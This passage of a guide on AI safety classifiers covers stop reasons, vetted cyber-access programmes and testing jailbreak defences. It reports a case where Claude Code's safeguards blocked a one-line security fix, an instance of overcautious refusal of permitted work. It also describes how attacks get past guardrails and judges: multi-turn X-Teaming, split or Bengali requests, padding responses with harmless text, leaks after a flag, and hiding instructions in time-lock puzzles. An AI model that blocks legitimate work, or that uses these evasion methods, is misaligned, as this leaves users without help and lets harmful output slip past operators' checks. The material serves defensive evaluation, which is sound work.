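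| Blocked before output | There is none | Use a fallback model or explain the block | Sending the same request to the same model |
| Blocked midway | No, unless a streaming fallback has finished it | Discard the text, then use a fallback or explain | Asking the same model to continue |

#### Recovering a response that was cut

Continuing a cut-off response is usually cheaper than starting again. Suppose an answer that needs 1,500 tokens is cut off at 1,024, and the model costs $20 per million output tokens and $4 per million input tokens. Starting again costs 3 cents in output. Continuing costs about 1.4 cents, for 476 new output tokens plus the partial answer as input. Both figures exclude the cost of the first attempt.

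When a response is cut off, continuing from where it stopped works well enough for ordinary prose. Starting again is safer for data and code, because a continuation may repeat a line or open the structure a second time. Anthropic also advises starting again, with a higher limit, when a response is cut off inside a tool call.

Raising the length limit doesn't always fix a response that was cut off. OpenAI warns that in its JSON mode, a model that hasn't been explicitly told to write JSON may produce blank space until it reaches the limit. A higher limit would only allow more blank space, so the builder has to add the missing instruction to the prompt.

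Automatic continuation also raises the effective length limit. Anthropic's sample code allows three requests of 4,096 tokens each, so the user can receive up to 12,288 tokens. An operator who set the limit to control costs should also cap the total.

#### What goes wrong when software confuses them

The most dangerous mistake is to continue a blocked response automatically. A simple program may treat any response that ends mid-sentence as one that reached the length limit, and request the rest. With Anthropic's models, this normally results in another refusal. With a classifier that reads only the latest response, it might work, and the shop's own software would then be helping a user collect a prohibited answer in pieces. On a service that counts suspicious requests, five automatic attempts could also be counted as five flagged requests instead of one, bringing the shop closer to a suspension.

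The opposite mistake is less dangerous but wasteful. If the program treats a length cut as a block, it sends the request to a weaker model, which may well reach the same limit. The shop also records a false alarm when the classifier flagged nothing, and might raise the classifier's threshold as a result.

A block can leave a data structure incomplete, just as a length limit can. OpenAI notes that JSON stopped by its content filter may be partial. A refusal from the model may not follow the requested structure, so OpenAI returns it in a separate field. The shop's order program should check the stop reason and then check for a refusal before it reads the order.

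Agents need an extra check because the first model may have written a tool call, such as an instruction to place an order, before the block. Anthropic tells builders to drop such calls from the conversation when a fallback model takes over. But software that runs each call as soon as it appears in the stream may already have placed the order, and dropping the call won't cancel it.

Anthropic counts blocked responses as successful, even listing them as "succeeded" in batch jobs, so an alarm based on error rates won't go off. On Azure, a blocked prompt produces an error, and a program that retries every failed call will keep sending the prompt. Agents make both problems more likely because one turn can involve several model calls. Anthropic notes that a fallback setting doesn't carry over to calls made from inside a tool, so the developer has to configure it for each of those calls.

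### Verified access for professionals

A fallback or an explanation is little help to a security researcher whose ordinary work keeps setting off the classifier. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer programmes that relax the cybersecurity safeguards for vetted people and organisations.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company revised on 6 October 2026, has three levels.

| Level | Who can apply | Work it covers | Target for a decision |
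|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals, including open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Two days |
| Red Team | Organisations that test security by attacking systems with permission, up to 75 users | Penetration testing and writing exploits | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Organisations that test critical systems, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | None; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

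Approval changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, and only on recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Biology classifiers still apply, as do bans on extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. Anthropic warns that approved users may still have some permitted work blocked.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has a Blue level for most defensive work and a Red level that needs separate approval. OpenAI's newer API reports which level applied to each response, so a team that still gets blocked can check whether its access is active. *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that vetting won't prevent all misuse and presents vetting as an addition to the other safeguards.

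#### What members give up

The main drawback is the loss of privacy. Individuals who apply to Anthropic need a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic says an outside company, Persona, holds both. Members must also let Anthropic retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse, although organisations that already have a retention exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can keep it for internal work. OpenAI handles retention separately, and its approval doesn't include zero data retention.

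Members also take on security duties. For Defense access, Anthropic requires multi-factor authentication and a new API key at least every seven days, and it will stop accepting long-lived keys on 15 December 2026. These rules make sense because a stolen key would give the thief the same relaxed safeguards. Under OpenAI's contract terms, organisations must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over use of their access that broke the terms, and the usual limits on their liability don't apply.

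Neither programme helps much with a public chatbot. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* limits access to approved internal users and rules out customer-facing products. Anthropic can separately approve a security firm whose staff use Claude on a client's behalf, or a defensive product whose customers can't direct the model. Anthropic doesn't yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts.

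#### The objections

*Fuck your AI safeguards* (./techtipsy, 19 November 2026) is a blunt blog post by a product engineer who had asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product they were working on. Claude Code found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer objected to waiting days for approval, handing over a passport or ID, losing any retention exemption and perhaps being rejected anyway, all for permission to protect their own service. They switched to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that anybody can download and run, which confirmed the flaw, helped to fix it and verified the fix.

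The complaint about retention overlooks Anthropic's exception, and one account doesn't show how often such blocks happen. But Anthropic says that everyday work such as reviewing code and patching known problems shouldn't need the programme. If the engineer's account is accurate, the classifier blocked something close to what Anthropic means to allow everyone, and Anthropic should fix that by improving the classifier rather than by having people apply to the programme.

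The engineer also argues that criminals don't apply for approval and instead use open models with the safeguards removed. This argument is strongest for tasks that open models can already do, because blocking those tasks delays honest users and barely affects attackers. Anthropic made a similar argument about the Fable 5 bypass. But vetting may keep some attackers from doing things that only the restricted model can do, such as carrying out a long attack on a well-defended network. As open models improve, an operator that relies on vetting has to keep checking which tasks those models still can't do.

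## Testing the controls against jailbreaks, and what gets through

After setting the length limit, classifiers and thresholds, an operator still has to find out how often harmful text reaches users. Testers send harmful and harmless requests through the finished system, and a judge assesses the responses. The result depends heavily on which requests the testers choose, how hard they try to get past the controls, and how often the judge is wrong.

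### Choosing the requests

Plainly worded harmful requests are too easy a test to use alone. Yeo and colleagues put 100 of them to three language models, which refused every one. They then ran a program that rewrites a refused request and tries again, and it succeeded on 88% to 99% of the same requests, depending on the model. Plain requests are still worth including, because a harmful answer to one usually means the system is misconfigured.

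The harmless requests should include some that resemble the harmful ones. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. In one pair, the harmful request is for a business plan for a fake charity, and the harmless one is for a description of businesses that have misused donations. A classifier that flags both is reacting to the topic. Chao and colleagues concede that some of the harmless requests are borderline and that companies might disagree about them. Paired requests produce far more false alarms than ordinary traffic does, so the operator needs a sample of real conversations as well.

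Tests often use 100 attacks, which is too few to show that attacks rarely succeed. If all 100 fail, the true success rate could still be 3%, because at that rate 100 attacks would all fail about one time in 20 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a rate above 0.3% takes about 1,000 attempts without a success. The operator should also record how many tries each attack gets. Yeo and colleagues allowed one of their attacks up to 200 tries per request, and its measured success rate would probably have been much lower with only one.

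### Testing the whole pipeline

The share of attacks that a classifier misses can differ widely from the share that produce harmful responses. Wang and colleagues tested 13 guardrail configurations on Llama-3-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. Prompt Guard, a classifier also from Meta, missed all 315 attack prompts written in Bengali. Only 4.4% of those attacks produced a harmful response, but the rate was the same without any guardrail.

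SmoothLLM is a guardrail that makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes characters in each, and takes a vote on the responses. It helped against attacks that append gibberish, but it raised the success rate of one set of multi-turn attacks from 22.7% to 89.3%. An operator would see this only by running the attacks with and without the guardrail.

Errors in the surrounding software can let prohibited text through even when the classifier flags it correctly. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, one attacker appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most prohibited questions in a domain. Sharma and colleagues discovered that the classifier had flagged the responses correctly, but an implementation error let users receive up to 128 more tokens (about 95 words) after each flag. The classifier's log would have recorded these as successful blocks, so a tester has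 to save what the user's program received.

The hardware shop should send test messages through its own chat window, with streaming, automatic retries and the fallback model all running, and repeat the test whenever any of them changes. Cunningham and colleagues report finding further infrastructure bugs that worked as jailbreaks, and count reliable infrastructure as a security requirement.

### Known jailbreaks and attackers who adapt

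The easiest test to run replays a fixed collection of known jailbreaks. Its results are comparable from month to month, so it is good for catching a change that has weakened the system. However, it overstates how safe the system is. Chao and colleagues point out that attacks developed against an undefended model give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate, because nobody designed them to get past the defence being tested.

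Researchers can score such a test in two ways, and *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses both. The first compares the attack success rate with and without the defence. The second measures what share of prompts that have already jailbroken the model the detector recognises, and how often it flags harmless prompts. The second method isolates the detector, but the jailbreak prompts all predate it. Lin and colleagues therefore also rerun two attack programs against the defended model, which lets the programs adjust to the defence.

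Results can change completely when attackers adjust their attack. The table gives Wang and colleagues' figures for some of their guardrails. The first column of results is an average across eight attack methods. The second is for X-Teaming, in which several language models plan a conversation with the target, check its progress and revise the plan.

| Guardrail on Llama-3-8B | Success rate, average of eight attacks | Success rate, X-Teaming |
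|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 91% |
| Llama Guard, reading responses | 13.3% | 96% |
| GradientCuff | 8.6% | 64% |
| WildGuard, reading prompts | 4.1% | 96% |
| GuardReasoner, reading responses | 4.0% | 95% |
| GuardReasoner, reading prompts | 3.7% | 92% |

The best guardrail in the first column cut the average by three-quarters but did not reduce X-Teaming's success rate. With 100 attack goals, the small rises above 91% could be due to chance. Only GradientCuff, which examines the model's gradients instead of its text, noticeably reduced X-Teaming's success rate, and the attack still worked almost two times in three. GradientCuff also flagged 8.3% of ordinary questions, more than any other guardrail tested.

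Adaptation can't fully explain X-Teaming's success, because two of the eight other attacks also adjust to the guardrail, and the better guardrails mostly stopped them. X-Teaming also spreads the attack over a conversation in which each message may look innocent. It still succeeded at least 95% of the time against the three guardrails that read the conversation history as well as the latest response.

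These figures come from general-purpose guardrails on an old, small model, so they don't carry over to a classifier that a company has trained for one dangerous subject. But Yeo and colleagues, who tested other attacks, similarly found that classifiers gave limited protection and caused some refusals of harmless requests.

### Checking the judge

Large tests usually use a model as the judge. Chao and colleagues compared six automated judges on 300 examples: 200 jailbreak prompts with their responses, and 100 harmless exchanges that resembled harmful ones. Three experts labelled the jailbreak examples and agreed about 95% of the time. The study used their majority vote as the correct label.

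These are early models, and better ones have replaced most of them. The last column, calculated from their error rates, shows the attack success rate each judge would measure if the true rate were 10%.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless called harmful | Harmful called harmless | Reported success rate if the truth is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% | 67% |
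| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% | 12% |
| HarmBench judge | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% | 21% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 18% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% | 20% |

If the true rate were 10%, even the judge with the highest agreement would give an estimate twice as high. The same effect lowers a classifier's precision when harm is rare. Llama Guard's estimate is closest to 10% only because its false positives and false negatives happen to cancel out. If the true rate were 50%, its estimate would be 24%.

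An operator who knows a judge's error rates can correct for them. Let f be the share of harmless responses that the judge calls harmful, and m the share of harmful responses that it misses. If the true success rate is T, the judge reports:

R = T × (1 − m) + (1 − T) × f

Solving for T gives:

T = (R − f) / (1 − m − f)

With Llama-3-70B as the judge, a reported rate of 20% becomes (0.20 − 0.116) / (1 − 0.055 − 0.116), or about 10%. The correction works only if the false positive rate f and the miss rate m were measured on responses like those in the test. The operator can measure them by having two people label a few hundred of the system's own responses, including many harmful and many harmless ones.

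#### What agreement figures hide

Newer language model judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts independently labeled 700 responses and agreed on 93.4% of them. Three language models agreed with the experts on 88.5% to 97.1% of responses, and DeepSeek-V3 agreed with each expert more often than the experts agreed with each other. Above the level of agreement between people, a higher agreement rate may only mean that the judge's labels reflect one person's labeling habits.

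High agreement can also come from lopsided data. If 90% of the responses in a test are harmful, a judge that labels everything harmful agrees with people 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, Llama Guard agreed with people on 77.2% of one model's responses, but kappa was only 0.145. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 73% agreement. On another model's responses, the same judge reached 92.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.827. A judge that works well on one model can therefore be nearly useless on another. The researchers also tried two other judges, whose reported attack success rates differed by about 30% on two of the models.

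Human experts can miss the same attacks as the judge. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) reports that its judge matched the majority of three experts on 98 of 100 multi-turn conversations, but the judge and the experts looked only at the last response in each conversation. Both might rate an attack as harmless if it spreads harmful material over several responses, and the 98% agreement rate would not reflect that error.

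*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, combines several automated judges and calibrates them on 859 responses that people labelled. Nine reviewers first labelled the same 40 responses. Their reliability was 0.88 on the final verdict, but only 0.54 and 0.63 on the narrower questions of whether a response legitimised harm or enabled it. A single reviewer labelled the rest. The 859 responses come from just 15 underlying requests. None were produced by two attacks that the benchmark added later, so the judges' verdicts on those attacks warrant more caution.

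#### Changing the form of a response

A judge should give the same verdict on the same content, however it is worded. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested this on 100 of Chao and colleagues' examples, half of them harmful. They had a model rewrite the responses in different styles, and a person confirmed that the correct labels had hardly changed. In a separate test, they added harmless text before and after the original responses. The table shows the share of harmful responses that each judge missed.

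| Judge | Original | Rewritten as a story | Harmless text added before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench judge | 12% | 36% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% |

WildGuard was the best judge on the original responses but missed every harmful one after the addition. That change had little effect on the HarmBench judge, but it missed up to 94% of harmful responses when enough harmless text followed them. With only 50 harmful examples, each response counts for two percentage points, so the small differences mean little, but the large ones are far too big to be chance.

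Operators also use three of these four judges as classifiers. If an operator uses the same model for both jobs, the judge will probably miss every harmful response that the classifier misses, and the test will show that nothing got through. The judge should therefore be a different kind of model from the classifier, and a person should read a sample of the responses the judge labels harmless.

### Anthropic's paid attackers

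Developers can use programs to run thousands of attacks at low cost, and recruit people to think of new ones. In a 2025 programme, Anthropic invited 405 participants through HackerOne, which connects businesses with security testers, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten prohibited questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

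To decide whether an answer counted, Sharma and colleagues collected answers from a model without safeguards. A language model turned these into a marking scheme for each question, with a point for each important piece of information. Another model then marked the attackers' results against this scheme. This method measures how much usable detail an attacker obtains, which HarmBench does not measure.

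The researchers estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours in total, with a plausible range of roughly 3,200 to 7,400. Nobody got answers to all ten questions that scored at least half as many marks as the unguarded model's. When answers had to be about as detailed as the unguarded model's, nobody got more than six. Participants did extract some harmful information. These results came from the early prototype classifiers, which were too strict for a real product and had a very high rate of false alarms.

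#### The 2026 counts

Cunningham and colleagues repeated the exercise on four later systems, using eight questions. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack got answers to at least six of the eight questions, with each answer scoring at least half as many marks as the unguarded model's. They did not count an attack that got full answers to only five.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | 95% interval |
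|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production system (probe, then classifier) | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The intervals are not in the paper. They assume that vulnerabilities turn up independently at a constant rate of λ per thousand attempts. The chance of finding exactly k of them in N thousand attempts then follows the Poisson formula:

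P(k) = e^(−λN) × (λN)ᵏ / k!

For the production system, N is 198. If λ were 0.028, the expected number would be about 5.6, and the chance of finding one or none would be 2.5%. If λ were 0.0001, the chance of finding even one would be about 2%. A single discovery is reasonably compatible with any rate between these two.

The intervals for the first and last systems overlap for most of their length, but the two rates could still differ, so a direct comparison is fairer. If both systems had the same underlying rate, the 14 vulnerabilities would on average be split in proportion to the number of attempts, and the production system would have one or none of them about 15% of the time, which is too often to treat the ranking as proven.

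Grouping the three later systems, which all read the response together with the prompt, makes the evidence somewhat stronger. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. If the rates were equal, these systems would have 8 or fewer of the 21 total vulnerabilities only about 4% to 5% of the time. But this grouping was chosen after the results were known, which makes a low percentage easier to find.

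The real uncertainty is probably larger. The discoveries aren't independent, because attackers learn from each attempt and may turn one weakness into several reported vulnerabilities. The count of attempts also covers only users whose requests the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues set this threshold to exclude people using the free access for something else, but it could also exclude an attacker who rarely triggered the classifiers.

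The test conditions also changed, and the four systems guarded three different models. For the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their marking schemes, to practise on. They also raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions. Practice should have made vulnerabilities in the later systems easier to find, which would favour the earlier systems in the comparison. The new rewards could have favoured either the earlier or the later systems.

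#### Universal jailbreaks and the time they took

Some of the high-risk attacks got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the unguarded model's marks. Four of these worked against the first system, and the people who found them reported spending 27 hours on average. One worked against the exchange classifier and took 100 hours to find. Participants in the bounty programme found none that worked against either of the last two systems.

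Expert attackers working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage cascade that several hundred thousand paid attempts had missed, although Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. The production system may have similar weaknesses that the 198,000 attempts against it didn't reveal. The UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI also attacked various versions of the classifiers, but the paper does not report their results separately.

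The production system's one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, in a campaign of about 1,736 hours. The same Poisson calculation gives an average of between 310 and 69,000 hours of work per discovery. The lower end is about eight weeks of full-time work for one person, which a determined group could easily put in. Ruling out a rate above 0.010 discoveries per thousand attempts would take about 300,000 attempts, even if the campaign found nothing.

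### What classifiers catch and what they miss

Classifiers are most reliable with responses that state harmful information plainly and with jailbreaks similar to those in their training data. Sharma and colleagues tested a later, more practical version of their classifiers on synthetic jailbreaks kept out of the training data. The guarded system refused over 95% of these, compared with 14% for the model alone. This was a favourable setting because the test, though it included new attacks, covered the same subject as the training data.

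A classifier's performance can drop sharply when the attack changes. The table shows the share of attack prompts that got past three classifiers in Wang and colleagues' tests. These classifiers checked only the user's prompt, and the model refused some of the attack prompts they missed.

| Type of attack | Prompt Guard | WildGuard | GuardReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts collected from the internet | 0% | 3% | 1% |
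| Automatic variations on known templates | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Requests broken into harmless-looking parts | 94% | 50% | 36% |
| Requests in Bengali | 100% | 80% | 35% |
| Prepared multi-turn conversations | 99.5% | 76% | 74% |

Prompt Guard would have looked perfect to an operator who tested it only on the first two types. GuardReasoner, which reasons about a prompt before classifying it, did best on the last three types but still let through about three-quarters of the multi-turn attacks. It was also one of the slowest classifiers.

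#### Disguised and scattered content

Disguised and scattered requests also exposed weaknesses in Anthropic's first 2026 system. An exchange classifier makes such attacks harder, but it can still fail if neither the prompt nor the response makes the meaning clear.

Two disguised attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's science score from 74.2% to 32.3% under the first and 49% under the second. These drops understate what the attacker loses, because the test is multiple choice with four options and guessing would score 25%. The model kept about 15% of its advantage over guessing under the first attack and nearly half of it under the second.

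The loss of accuracy grows when a task has several steps. If a procedure requires three correct answers and the chances are independent, the model gets all three right 41% of the time without disguise (0.742³), 12% under the better attack and 3% under the other. Sharma and colleagues argue that reliability matters most to people without expertise, because they can't tell which answers are wrong. An expert could spot many of the errors and ask again, so the loss of accuracy protects less against the people most capable of doing harm.

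#### Dual-use material and other subjects

The purpose of dual-use material is unclear even though its meaning is clear. This may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-5.6 safeguards had lower recall for cybersecurity than for biology, although the two test sets may not have been equally difficult. Testing is also harder with dual-use material because reviewers may disagree about the right label. An operator should report these cases separately, with the share on which reviewers disagreed, so that they don't obscure the results for clear cases.

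A classifier also misses whatever its policy leaves out. One trained on chemical weapons isn't trained to flag a fake review or a customer's home address. The classifier is working as designed, but the harm still reaches the user. The hardware shop should base its test set on the list of things it doesn't want its chatbot to say, including those that no classifier covers. Otherwise the test can only show whether the classifier catches what it was designed to catch.

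### What theory says about filters

Better training and testing can reduce misses, but some may be impossible for any outside filter to prevent. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models, no efficient prompt filter can separate harmful prompts from innocent ones.

Their main proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to open. In the best-known version, opening the puzzle means repeatedly squaring a number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by N, the product of two large primes. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so adding more computers doesn't speed it up. Someone who knows the two primes can take a shortcut, which needs only a few thousand steps for a puzzle with a million squarings and a 2,048-bit N.

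The argument starts with a program that writes innocent prompts by making many random choices between equally natural wordings. An attacker can write prompts the same way but replace the random numbers with the digits of a puzzle that hides an instruction. These digits look random to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle. A model built for the purpose can recover the digits from the wording, solve the puzzle and follow the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, so it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

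Two further theorems cover models that cooperate with the attacker. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, or if the model has a public key that the attacker can use, a filter fails even with much more time, as long as that time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. That isn't enough time to break the encryption.

Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on filters that read both the prompt and the response. For any model, there is a second model with a similar running time, and a definition of harm that makes all the second model's outputs harmful. No efficient filter can distinguish those outputs from the first model's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. Filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them face a related limit.

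#### What the proofs assume

The theorems prove that such models exist, but not that ordinary chatbots are among them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their main construction behaves in a contrived way. Commercial models haven't been built to look for locked messages in a customer's choice of words. The proofs also depend on cryptographic assumptions that most experts accept but nobody has proved.

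The result about responses applies only where harm is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues note that a filter is trivial to build if it is easy to tell whether a response is harmful. Plain instructions for making a weapon are fairly easy to recognise. As a hard case, Ball and colleagues describe a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain kinds of client. The harm may show only after someone carries out the plan.

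They defend the wider relevance of the proofs by pointing to cryptography, where attacks that looked artificial at first have later caused real losses. In 2016, a thief used a weakness of this kind to steal more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain. The comparison is a reason for caution, but it can't show that the same will happen with language models.

The main theorem assumes that the filter does much less computation than the model. This does match common practice, since operators choose small classifiers because they cost less to run. A jailbreak can exploit the same difference without any cryptography by disguising a prompt so that the large model can decode it but the small classifier can't. A larger classifier narrows the gap but costs more to run. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would keep an untrusted model if a trusted filter were equally capable.

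The theorems cover external filters that have no access to the model's internal activations. A linear probe reads those activations, which may change once the model has decoded a hidden request, so the proofs leave open whether a probe would detect the request.
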